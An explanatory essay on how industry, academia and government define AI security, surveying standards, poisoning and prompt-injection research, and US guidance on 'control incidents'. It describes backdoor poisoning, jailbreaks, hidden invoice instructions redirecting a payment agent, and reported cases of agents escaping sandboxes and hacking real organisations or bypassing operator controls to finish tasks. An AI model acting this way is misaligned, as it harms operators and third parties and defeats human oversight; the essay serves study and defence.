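# Whether industry, academia and government should jointly define AI security, and who could convene them

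## What the term covers and why its meaning matters for testing

AI security is a field of engineering and public policy that deals with attacks on artificial-intelligence systems, the harm such systems can do, or both, depending on who is using the term. In the narrow sense, it means keeping attackers away from a model, its data and the software around it. In the outward sense, it means protecting people and states from harm that somebody does with an AI system or that the system does by itself. A bank that buys a chatbot will usually have the narrow sense in mind and a government worried about AI-designed weapons the outward one, but both may ask a supplier for "security testing".

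What the term should mean and who should define it are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. The definition could come from companies, universities and government together, from a government security agency, or from companies and the specialist groups that write technical standards. Someone may favour the narrow meaning and still want a government agency to set it, or may want every sector involved precisely because they have no settled view of the meaning.

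### Safety and security before AI

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before chatbots existed. Safety concerns harm that occurs without an attacker, such as when a valve sticks or an operator misreads a dial, while security concerns harm caused by an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds this distinction in aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry, power grids and information systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "nuclear safety" for the prevention of accidents and "nuclear security" for protection against malicious acts, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*.

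The distinction between AI safety and AI security remains useful because the two need different tools. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text with a public formula. Bob runs the formula on what he receives, and if noise has changed a letter, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who changes the message on purpose, because she can use the same formula to attach a new number. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which includes a secret key in the calculation. Both noise and tampering can leave Bob with a wrong message, but only the eavesdropper adapts to the defence.

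Safety and security also treat probability differently. Engineers may tolerate a fault that occurs by accident once in a million runs, but Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the route to that fault can trigger it every time. Safety engineers can therefore rely on past frequencies, while security engineers look for the weakest point and assume that somebody will find it. Menon and Vidalis, writing on safety-critical systems, add that the two fields accept risk by different criteria and that redundancy, which is common in safety engineering, works poorly in cybersecurity. For example, a spare pump of the same make is useful when the first one wears out, but less useful against an intruder who knows how to break that make of pump.

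Even so, the meanings of "safety" and "security" never settled. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps, which are a particular problem when several engineering disciplines share a project. Spiekermann lists German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish among the many languages that often use one word for both ideas.

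Part of the trouble is that two different tests are used to separate safety from security. The first is whether somebody meant to cause the harm. Lin and colleagues use this test, as does In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies, which classes the copying of a model as an intentional AI incident and user error as an unintentional one. The second test is what needs protection. Qi and colleagues write that, traditionally, safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from outsiders. Nuclear practice relies on intent alone, since both fields protect people, property and the environment, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2019).

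Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for malicious code and gets it. This is a security matter if judged by intent, because the fraudster meant harm. But it is a safety matter if judged by what needs protecting, because nobody broke into the chatbot and the victim is a third party. A fair amount of the disagreement over AI security is about how to classify cases like this one.

### Target, tool and source of harm

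An AI system is a target when an attacker wants to steal it, corrupt it or take it over. Lin and colleagues describe such cases in terms of an asset, an adversary and a weakness the adversary can exploit. The most valuable asset is often the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has in effect copied the model.

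Attackers can also use data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), cites a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In the experiment, as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, in models of very different sizes.

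In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows them. The attacker needs no access to the model's training. The attack works because a language model processes the user's request and the web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

The system is a tool when somebody uses it against others, for example to write scam messages or malware. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It involves the system as both target and tool, because the attacker first defeats the model's guardrail and then uses the model against somebody else. Qi and colleagues recount a dispute over whether jailbreaks deserve concern. Critics pointed out that the bomb-making advice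 from jailbroken models was naive and impractical. But the guardrail is part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the advice is useless. The critics also had a stronger case in 2024 than they have now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

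An AI system can also cause harm that nobody told it to cause. For example, a medical model might misread an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, or an AI agent (a system that uses tools and acts with little supervision) might delete files while tidying up. Preventing this kind of harm is the traditional core of AI safety. People who use "AI security" in the outward sense disagree about whether the term includes it.

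An AI system can have more than one role in the same event. When a hacker takes over a self-driving car, the car's AI is the target, but the crash that follows also harms people. Classifications differ in which roles they list separately. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which correspond roughly to AI as a tool, AI as a source of harm, and effects on society such as disruption of the labour market. They have no separate category for attacks on the AI system itself, which might be the only AI risks a company's security department considers.

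### One assistant, several tests

An AI assistant that reads its owner's email and can make payments would be close to products that already exist. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* records that in March 2026 the bank Santander and the card company Mastercard reported a live payment made by an AI agent under ordinary banking regulation, which they called a European first. Before testing such an assistant, a tester needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what needs protection. The tester then uses it to set the scope of testing, which is the list of assets, attackers and harms that the test will cover.

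A tester who takes AI security to mean protecting the AI system from attackers might send the assistant an invoice with hidden text telling it to pay a different account. The assistant fails if it pays that account or forwards its owner's mail to a stranger. A tester concerned with misuse would instead pose as a criminal who owns the assistant, and ask it for two hundred personal letters to pensioners and a schedule of small transfers to hide the proceeds. Even a perfect defence against hidden instructions would not help here, because the request comes openly from the owner. A tester concerned with harm that nobody asked for would give the assistant a month of ordinary mail and check whether it pays a bill twice or renews a subscription because the reminder sounded urgent. The same assistant could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, so a buyer who sees only the words "security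 tested" cannot know which one it passed.

Testers mostly use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, or benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored so that systems can be compared. Either can yield an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. That number means little without the threat model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model proved vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. Attackers could see the full conversation, which someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox normally cannot. Dropping the concealment rule would have left the rates the same or raised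 them, while hiding the conversation from attackers would presumably have lowered them. The rates don't cover cases where the agent's own user is the criminal.

A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring than it looks because an attacker can try repeatedly, which makes security engineers' habit of considering the worst case useful here. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, an attacker who sent 200 emails would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

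Even within an agreed scope, the wording of red-teaming instructions matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some instructions never state what counts as harmful, while others list categories with criteria for each. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed while varying the instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Attack success rates were higher when instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of it. They conclude that "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." The result about definitions calls for some caution, because it is hard to separate their effect from other differences between only five source texts. The conclusion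 about coverage does not depend on that result, since an exercise that asks only for hidden-instruction attacks is unlikely to find other kinds of harm.

Definitions also affect funding and law. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against adversaries under a separate programme. They also describe a mismatch that can go unnoticed at the time, in which academics call for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these cover attackers, but policymakers who keep the older distinction between safety and security leave attackers out.

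### The organisations involved

The same organisations turn up throughout the debate:

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US standards institute; NIST (2025) published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine-learning systems.
- NIST's centre for AI testing and standards began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, as NIST records, it became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it now bears the name CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
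- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models. It was the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, when Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* covered the change of name.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the US signals-intelligence agency and also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the US civilian agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure.
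- OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, which now include lists for AI.
- CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry-led group that publishes practical guidance such as CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026).
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes technical standards for Europe, many of which companies use elsewhere.
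- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, brings together national standards bodies to agree on worldwide standards.
- The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private US institutions that advise the government through expert panels.

In US government documents, "super intelligence" (SI), as in the American centre's name, means AI at any level of capability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, and that some still write AI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

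### What industry, academia and government bring

Companies have the systems, so their engineers can inspect weights and training data, test a model before release, and see real attacks in their service records. But companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents private and to prefer a definition that their products already satisfy. Academic researchers contribute expertise in designing fair tests and telling real effects from noise. They are also somewhat independent, though many need a company's permission to study its best models closely. Governments can make laws and draw on intelligence about hostile states, including material they cannot share with companies or universities.

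*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, written in a personal capacity and not for the OECD, proposes a similar division of labour. Government AI institutes would align testing methods, universities would deepen knowledge of attack and defence, and cybersecurity authorities would put the lessons into practice.

Government and industry already work together on some testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, voluntary agreements with developers, and coordination with the intelligence agencies. Because the agreements are voluntary, the centre needs developers' consent for access that only they can give. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the agency tried out a draft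 playbook for AI security incidents with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The organisers of the prompt-injection competition developed their benchmark with frontier developers and government institutes.

People can cooperate on a test without agreeing on what "AI security" means. The organisers of a competition, for example, only need to write down one threat model for that event. But a definition that regulators, buyers and testers can all rely on needs a convener, the body that invites the parties, sets the agenda and publishes the result.

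## Definitions that concern attacks on AI systems

The American, European and international standards bodies that have written about AI security mostly start from a narrow definition, which is protecting AI systems from people who attack them. Supporters of this definition consider accidents and misuse no less important, but think they belong to a neighbouring field with its own methods. They also think that using one term for all these problems makes it unclear who should do what.

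### A definition based on intent

Lin and colleagues, three researchers at Ohio State University, define AI security narrowly, as an AI system's ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" while preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Computer-security engineers have long used those three terms for the goals of keeping secrets from outsiders, preventing tampering and keeping a system running for its users. The researchers define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions and the environment, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain.

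Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by their origins, the threats they deal with and the tools they use. AI safety took shape from the mid-2000s around the question of how to keep a hypothetical machine with general intelligence beneficial and under control, whereas AI security comes from the defence of computers against intruders. Safety deals with accidents, while security deals with deliberate acts. Their tools differ in the same way as Alice's checksum and her message authentication code. For AI systems, safety tools include training on human feedback and emergency shutdown, while security tools include access control, checks on incoming text and training on examples of attacks.

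A system can also be safe without being secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system that protects its data well but is unsafe because of built-in biases. Even people who define "safety" very broadly may define "security" narrowly. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, treated malicious use as a safety issue but defined security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

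The definition is less consistent when Lin and colleagues apply it to misuse. They sort misuse by intent, so a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting patient has a safety problem, while an attacker who gets past its filters to obtain malicious code has exposed a security problem. Their examples of chatbot security also include preventing people from deliberately using one to produce disinformation. But somebody who asks an unguarded chatbot for disinformation has not attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so the formal definition would exclude this case even though the test of intent would include it.

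Qi and colleagues use the other test, which avoids the problem because it depends on what needs protecting. Under this test, a request for disinformation is not a security matter if it leaves every component and function of the chatbot intact, whatever the user intends.

### What the official texts and standards cover

The main US government text is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025. People from NIST, the American and British AI institutes, Northeastern University and the technology company Cisco wrote it, so people from government, academia and industry have already agreed on a vocabulary for attacks. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and leaves conventional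 cyberattacks on the computers that run an AI system to existing taxonomies. It therefore covers a thief who reconstructs a model by sending it questions and studying the answers, but not one who copies the model's weights with a stolen password.

The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and NIST intends to update it as new attacks appear. In May 2026, the OECD's policy database still listed the March 2025 edition, under the entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

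When ETSI (2019) set up a group on AI security, it gave the group three aims: securing AI from attack, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. One of the group's first tasks was to write a threat ontology, a structured account of the concepts in the field and how they relate. ETSI wanted one because, it said, "there is no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". The group published it as ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology* (2022), and a successor committee extended it in ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

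The 2025 version breaks a threat down into an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. It applies to AI "both as a threat agent and as an attack target". In one of its examples, criminals used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. They did not attack an AI system, so a definition limited to such attacks would exclude this example.

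ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for companies, has a narrower scope. It treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity" and sets out 13 principles, from a system's design to its disposal. ETSI adopted this European standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard excludes systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. Unlike the NIST taxonomy, it includes a good deal of conventional cybersecurity, such as access control, so it covers a thief who uses a stolen password.

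Some of the requirements cover more than attacks. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and the last two can happen without malice. ETSI's committee also still works on the wider subject. Its page, *TC SAI*, lists threats from AI systems and the "societal security and safety aspects" of AI among its areas of work. ETSI therefore uses a broad meaning of AI security to decide what its experts study and a mostly narrow one to decide what companies must do.

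The newest of these texts is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published on 14 October 2026. Its scope statement covers "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems" (ISO/IEC, 2026). The standard informs organisations about the consequences of such threats and ways to detect and reduce them. The draft covered "security threats and failures" (ISO, 2025). The new wording moves the scope closer to deliberate attack, because a compromise usually implies an intruder, while a system can fail without one. IsecT's commentary on the published standard, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), confirms that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries.

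| Text | What needs protecting | Who attacks | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The model, its data, the computers it runs on, intellectual property and the functions the system performs | Hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders | Deliberate use of a weakness in the system or its surroundings |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The system's availability, integrity and privacy, and its owner's restrictions on use | Anyone, classified by what they control and know | Methods that exploit how machine learning works, but not conventional cyberattacks |
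| ETSI (baseline standard) | Models, data, prompts, interfaces and the computers used for training | No formal definition; examples include outsiders who abuse a model's interface | Manipulation through inputs or training data, along with conventional cyberattacks |
| ISO/IEC | AI systems throughout their life cycle | Mostly capable outsiders, in IsecT's reading | Threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning and model theft |

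### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability prevents other people from using the system, for example by feeding it inputs that take enormous amounts of computing to process. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), they add "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

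Attackers pursue these goals by several routes:

- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data or the model itself. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor.
- **Evasion** alters an input to a finished model so that the model misreads it. Researchers have altered stop signs, for instance, so that image-recognition systems took them for speed-limit signs.
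- **Privacy attacks** usually work by questioning a finished model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is revealing in itself if the data came from patients with a rare disease. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well.
- **Prompting attacks** use instructions written in ordinary language. Jailbreaks are direct, because the attacker is the system's user, while the hidden text in the email assistant's invoice would be an indirect attack.

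Vassilev and colleagues also ask what the attacker controls and knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs. White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to the attacks most outsiders could carry out.

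The other standards use many of the same categories. ETSI recommends that developers' threat models include data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. According to IsecT, ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen types of attack, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

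### Why ordinary cybersecurity is not enough

The experiment with 250 malicious documents gives companies a good reason to have separate standards for AI security, even if it is a branch of cybersecurity. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

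Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of each size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran each combination three times.

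Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

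Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, at the standard amount of training text. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, the attack would have taken about 7,000 poisoned documents of the same average length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

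A poisoner can publish pages on the public web and wait for a developer to collect them, without breaking into anything. Passwords and encryption protect the developer's computers, but they don't stop the developer from voluntarily downloading poisoned text. Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed since its publisher listed it. Hashes help if an attacker takes over a listed web address and replaces its contents, but they cannot reveal that a page was malicious from the start. Once a model has been trained on the poisoned text, there is no faulty line of code to repair, and the problem may not show up in tests that don't include the trigger.

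ETSI requires developers to document where they obtained public training data, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection, so that a developer who hears about a poisoned page can check whether it was in the training set.

The experiment does not show that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot. Its largest model was far smaller than today's frontier models, and the researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained further on clean text. But developers would need AI-specific methods to find out whether a backdoor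 had survived, and that is enough to justify treating the subject separately.

Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. The attackers used the service much as any sender of email would, but for a different purpose.

### The case for the narrow definition

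The narrow definition makes it fairly clear who is responsible for what. ETSI assigns almost every principle to developers, the operators who deploy a system, the data custodians who control its data, or some combination of them. For example, developers must provide security updates where possible, and operators must pass them on to users. Responsibility for fraud committed with a chatbot is harder to assign because the developer, the operator, the victim's bank and the police can each prevent only part of it.

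Lin and colleagues expect similar benefits for funding and law. A funding agency that distinguishes safety from security can see whether its money goes to work on accidents or on attacks. Legislators can write safety rules that cover testing before release, and security rules that cover cybersecurity standards and incident response.

Another advantage is that engineers already have many of the methods. Threat models, access control, incident plans and public channels for reporting weaknesses all existed before chatbots, and much of ETSI's standard adapts them to AI. However, Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, while nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. ETSI warns that a higher level of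 risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply its controls.

Narrow claims are also easier to test. Suppose a developer claims that nobody who controls 250 documents in its training data can make its model produce gibberish on command. A tester knows what the attacker has, what they want and what would prove the claim wrong, none of which is clear from a claim that the model "will not harm the public". ETSI noted in 2019 that testers of AI don't always know in advance what the correct output would be. But that difficulty also affects tests for accidents and misuse, so it does not favour a broader definition.

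### What the narrow definition leaves out

IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding insider threats and accidents, such as those caused by bugs and design flaws. It also objects that the standard covers threats that concern an AI system's owner but not those that concern users or third parties, such as hackers and spammers who use AI to learn new techniques. The omission of insiders is easy to fix, and Lin and colleagues already count malicious insiders as adversaries. The other gaps follow from the narrow definition.

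The email assistant could fall into both of them, by writing scam letters for its owner or by paying a bill twice.

Lin and colleagues would reply that leaving a harm out of AI security does not mean ignoring it. They write of safety and security that "Neither dimension can compensate for deficiencies in the other", and compare a secure but unsafe system to a bank vault on unsound foundations. They want a single risk management framework for both fields, with safety engineers and security experts on the same teams and red teaming that looks for both kinds of failure. They also argue that security in the narrow sense protects the public indirectly, because an attacker who switches off a content filter removes whatever safety it provided.

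Vassilev and colleagues deal with part of the objection by including misuse enablement. They argue that attackers use much the same techniques to get around restrictions whatever they want to do afterwards, so a taxonomy can classify the techniques without listing the forms of misuse. This brings jailbreaks into the narrow definition, but only where a developer has imposed a restriction. If a model has no rule against writing scam letters, a fraudster who asks for them has not circumvented anything. Under this definition, a developer could reduce the number of successful attacks by removing its guardrails. Somebody still has to decide which uses a model should refuse, because a classification of attacks does not determine this.

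Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries. If an AI agent bypassed its operator's controls to finish a task, although nobody told it to bypass them, this would be a safety failure under their definition, because no outsider intended it. But the operator would need some of the same defences as against a human intruder, such as limited permissions and monitoring that the agent cannot switch off. Such cases greatly weaken the argument that safety and security need different tools.

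Leaving the rest to safety specialists also requires somebody to give them the job, and a bank that asks its supplier only for "AI security" has not done that.

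## Definitions that concern harm done by AI systems

People who define AI security in the outward sense care more about the harm an AI system does to people than about whether anyone broke into it. The British and American governments have both written this concern into official documents, but for different harms. British ministers were mainly concerned with people misusing AI, while American agencies have dealt with AI agents that do things nobody asked for. Others have tried to combine the outward sense with the narrow one, or to keep both and manage them together.

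### The renaming of the UK institute

On 14 February 2025, the British government announced at the Munich Security Conference that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

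In all of these examples, somebody who means harm uses AI as a tool, and none requires an attack on an AI system. The British government had chosen a name that many specialists would understand differently. Axios reported that same month that experts "universally agree" on the narrow meaning of AI security. That overstated the agreement, because Qi and colleagues had already cited a definition from the security community that makes AI safety a part of AI security. Another part of government, the National Cyber Security Centre, already handled AI security in the narrow sense, and Kyle wrote that the institute would build on the centre's expertise.

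Kyle also included a risk that involves no criminal or hostile state. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" if they act without people directing them. The risks on his list are grouped together because the government considers them all serious threats to the country or its citizens. Neither of the usual tests for separating safety from security explains the list. One test is whether somebody intends harm, which need not be true when a model acts by itself. The other is whether the AI system is what needs protecting, but the victims of these risks are outside it.

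An institute can set its priorities that way, but it is difficult to use as a definition. Severity alone would not exclude bias, for example, because a biased system that decides millions of benefit claims could do more harm than many frauds. Kyle's reason for excluding bias and freedom of speech was that other parts of his department dealt with them. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work against bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. Supporters of the narrow definition make much the same argument when they leave accidents and misuse to a neighbouring field.

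Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected to the exclusion. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*, its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called it "simply incorrect" not to treat transparency and bias as key to safe AI. He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other. He said that if the government stopped looking at the data companies use to train AI models, it might leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

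The department replied that "Bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute". Kyle made the same point in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This answers the charge that the government had changed course, but not Dudfield's argument that bias and transparency should have been priorities.

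The reply also implies that the institute relabelled much of its work without changing it. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the institute's definitions of AI safety and AI security were compatible with the traditional distinction, in which safety means protecting the surroundings from the system. A test of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons would have been mostly a safety test under that distinction, but it became a security test in February 2025. Dane Sherrets, a researcher at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that some safety-related work, such as preventing models from generating child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. Kyle did announce some new work, including a criminal misuse team that would do research with the Home Office.

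The choice of word also had a political side. Axios noted that Britain and the United States had both just declined to sign a declaration in Paris calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, although it also covers things like keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He also warned against overly rigid definitions, even though his company sells security in the narrow sense.

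Full Fact thought the AI Security Institute's new remit was too narrow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, worried instead that the AI Security Institute might neglect the security of the models themselves. She took its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from their training. She welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute would investigate these risks, but feared that "under the banner of security" it might give the models superficial scrutiny and approve them before they were ready.

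Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle, by contrast, said in a written statement that the institute's work was rooted in partnerships with frontier AI companies, which allow the government to test new capabilities. Both positions have some merit, because a tester may see too little without a company's cooperation but may be reluctant to publish bad news if it depends on that cooperation. Khlaaf was commenting on the announcement, so her statement is a warning about what the institute might do, not evidence of what it did.

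### Agents that act without instructions

Kyle treated harm from the models themselves as mainly a future risk, but such harm soon occurred. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

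The US government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI is the government's term for AI).

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not harm anyone outside the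 organisation.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find weaknesses in a practice network inside a sandbox. The agent discovers a gap in the sandbox, reaches the internet and breaks into a real company's server because the answers are stored there. This is a control incident because the developer asked for hacking only inside the sandbox. If a monitor had cut the connection just before the agent got out, it would probably be a near-miss, the agencies' term for an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

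In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or information. The break-in in this example is both, because the agent caused it and the company's server was its target. A control incident can also happen outside the cyber domain, such as when an agent moves a physical machine without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes a payment that nobody approved. A thief who logs in with a stolen password causes only a cybersecurity incident.

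The two categories overlap more than the contrast between source and target suggests. The existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, quoted in the footnote, also includes violations of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies, and it does not mention malice. An agent that violates its operator's security policy could therefore cause both kinds of incident without accessing anyone else's computer.

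Another footnote covers prompt injection. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, because the instructions came from an adversarial source. They treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model the same way. Neither prompt injection nor a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident. If the email assistant pays a stranger because an invoice contained hidden instructions to do so, that is an attack, but the same payment without hidden instructions may be a control incident.

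This separation is useful in practice because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the operator needs to find the attacker's text and stop the agent from acting on similar text. An uninstructed action has no such text behind it, so the operator has to ask how the developer trained the agent, what the agent was trying to achieve and why it had access to the payment system.

But operators may not know at first which of the two has happened. They can see that money is missing, but they have to search the agent's records for an instruction that may not be there. If poisoned training data caused the behaviour, they may never find the trigger. Reporting rules that depended on the cause would be awkward to follow in the first hours, when a report is most useful.

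Cases that mix instructed and uninstructed actions are even harder to classify. For example, hidden text might ask an agent for a customer list it has no permission to see, and the agent might break into the database to get it. The attacker asked for the list but not for the break-in. The footnote treats actions "resulting from" a prompt injection as instructed, which would probably include the break-in. But if the operator had asked for the list and the agent had broken in to get it, the break-in would be uninstructed. Operators will have to use judgement in such cases, and the phrase "primary cause" leaves some room for it.

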